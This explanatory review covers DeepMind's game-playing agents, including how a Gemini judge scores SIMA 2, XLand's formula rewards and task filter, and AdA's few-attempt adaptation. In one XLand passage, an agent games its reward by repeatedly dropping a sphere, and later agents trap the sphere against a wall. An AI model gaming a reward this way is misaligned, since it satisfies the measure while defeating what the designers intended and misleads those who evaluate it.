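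Agreement on pairs shows that a judge ranks attempts correctly, but not that 50 is the right threshold for success. A judge that gives a successful attempt 45 and a failed one 20 ranks them correctly but counts both as failures, while one that gives them 90 and 60 counts both as successes. The researchers also collect yes-or-no ratings from people, which could test the threshold directly. That test should include videos from late in training, because the agent may by then make mistakes that didn't appear in the calibration videos.

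Because the automatic task setter is meant to choose achievable tasks, a rising success rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the tasks have become easier. If the judge wrongly passes most attempts at some skill, the task setter may also treat that skill as mastered and stop setting tasks for it. The fixed set of *ASKA* tasks avoids both problems, but the judge still scores the attempts.

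The improvement on the fixed *ASKA* tasks and in Genie 3 worlds depended on the judge. The results of the first *ASKA* and MineDojo tests, before the agent had practised in these games, didn't, and neither did its progress through *ASKA*'s technologies. The researchers could partly check the *ASKA* improvement fairly easily, because they already had programs that detect success from on-screen text. They could run these before and after practice and compare the improvement with the one in the judge's scores. In Genie 3, they would need people to watch the videos.

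### XLand: rewards without a judge

DeepMind had earlier trained agents on a vast range of tasks without needing a judge. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulator in which each goal is a formula about the state of the world. The formula might require a purple sphere to be near a black pyramid, or one player to see another. At every step, the simulator gives a reward of 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it isn't. This works for an enormous number of tasks, but only for goals that the formulas can express, whereas Gemini can judge any instruction that people can put into words.

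An exact reward can still have loopholes. One task gives a reward whenever a sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's hands. The designers wanted the agent to keep the sphere from rolling down a slope. Instead, an agent from a late stage of training repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. The next generation of agents threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often trapping it against a wall.

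XLand also generates the terrain, objects and other players. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, so Stooke and colleagues tested each proposed task by having the agent and a randomly acting policy attempt it ten times each. They used the task for training only if the random policy did badly and the agent usually beat it but rarely scored high. This filter doesn't need a difficulty scale like Avalon's. In a comparison late in the project, agents trained without it did about 65% worse on a measure of performance on harder games.

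After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent attempted each held-out task once, with its weights frozen. It earned some reward on 95% of them, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. A single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count, so the 95% measures how rarely the agent failed completely, not how well it played. When trained for another 100 million steps on a new task, which took about half an hour on DeepMind's hardware, the agent often improved greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

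### Adapting within a few attempts

The 2021 agent couldn't observe its reward during the test, so it had to recognise success from what it saw. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, which received its previous reward as an input and could try a task several times. AdA's weights were frozen during the test too, but it kept its memory between attempts.

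The new version of XLand has rules for combining objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The simulator can hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. If it brings the wrong pair together, it may destroy something it needs and have to wait until the world resets for the next attempt.

In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to earn more reward over these attempts. Because remembering earlier discoveries could help it earn more later, AdA learned to experiment and then use the results. In the test, it kept doing this using its memory, with no further change to its weights.

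The researchers gave AdA up to 13 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out tasks. All 13 attempts at a task take less than nine minutes. They compared AdA's score on the last attempt with its score when it had only one. Extra attempts improved its performance on more than 80% of the tasks. The score with one attempt measures how well AdA's existing skills transfer, and the improvement measures what it learns during the test.

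AdA also improved about as quickly as people on 30 hand-designed tasks, although the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed at some tasks that people could solve, including one that requires using one object to move another, a situation that very rarely arises in XLand.

AdA adapted much better with a network that could look back at specific moments in its memory than with a standard recurrent network. It also did much better when the researchers chose its training tasks with a filter like the 2021 one than when they drew tasks at random, and better still when they favoured tasks with high estimated regret.

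SIMA 2 changes its weights over several rounds of practice, so its rising scores in *ASKA* measure the whole training process, including the judge. AdA's improvement measures what a fixed network can learn in minutes, with a reward computed from the simulator's state. But AdA had already trained in many worlds with hidden rules of the same kind, while *ASKA*'s designers did not build their game to resemble SIMA 2's training games.

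The human baselines in *ASKA* include only first attempts, because people improved so quickly. A test like AdA's would also have avoided this limitation, by using repeated attempts to measure how quickly players improve. SIMA 2 would probably do poorly on such a test at present, because it remembers only a short stretch of recent play so that it can respond in time.

### After SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), offered access only to a small group of academics and game developers, so outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments. It also lists the agent's main weaknesses as difficulty with long tasks, short memory and imprecise control.

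Moufarek and Bolton (August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent in *From Atari to EVE Online*. They also announced plans for research in *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of people have shared one changing world for more than 20 years. They want to study agents that keep learning without forgetting, remember far more than current models can, and plan over weeks or months. The work will start in an offline copy without the live players. Those players create much of the game's economy, alliances and wars, so the researchers will presumably have to replace them with other agents to reproduce the changes that make the game a useful test.
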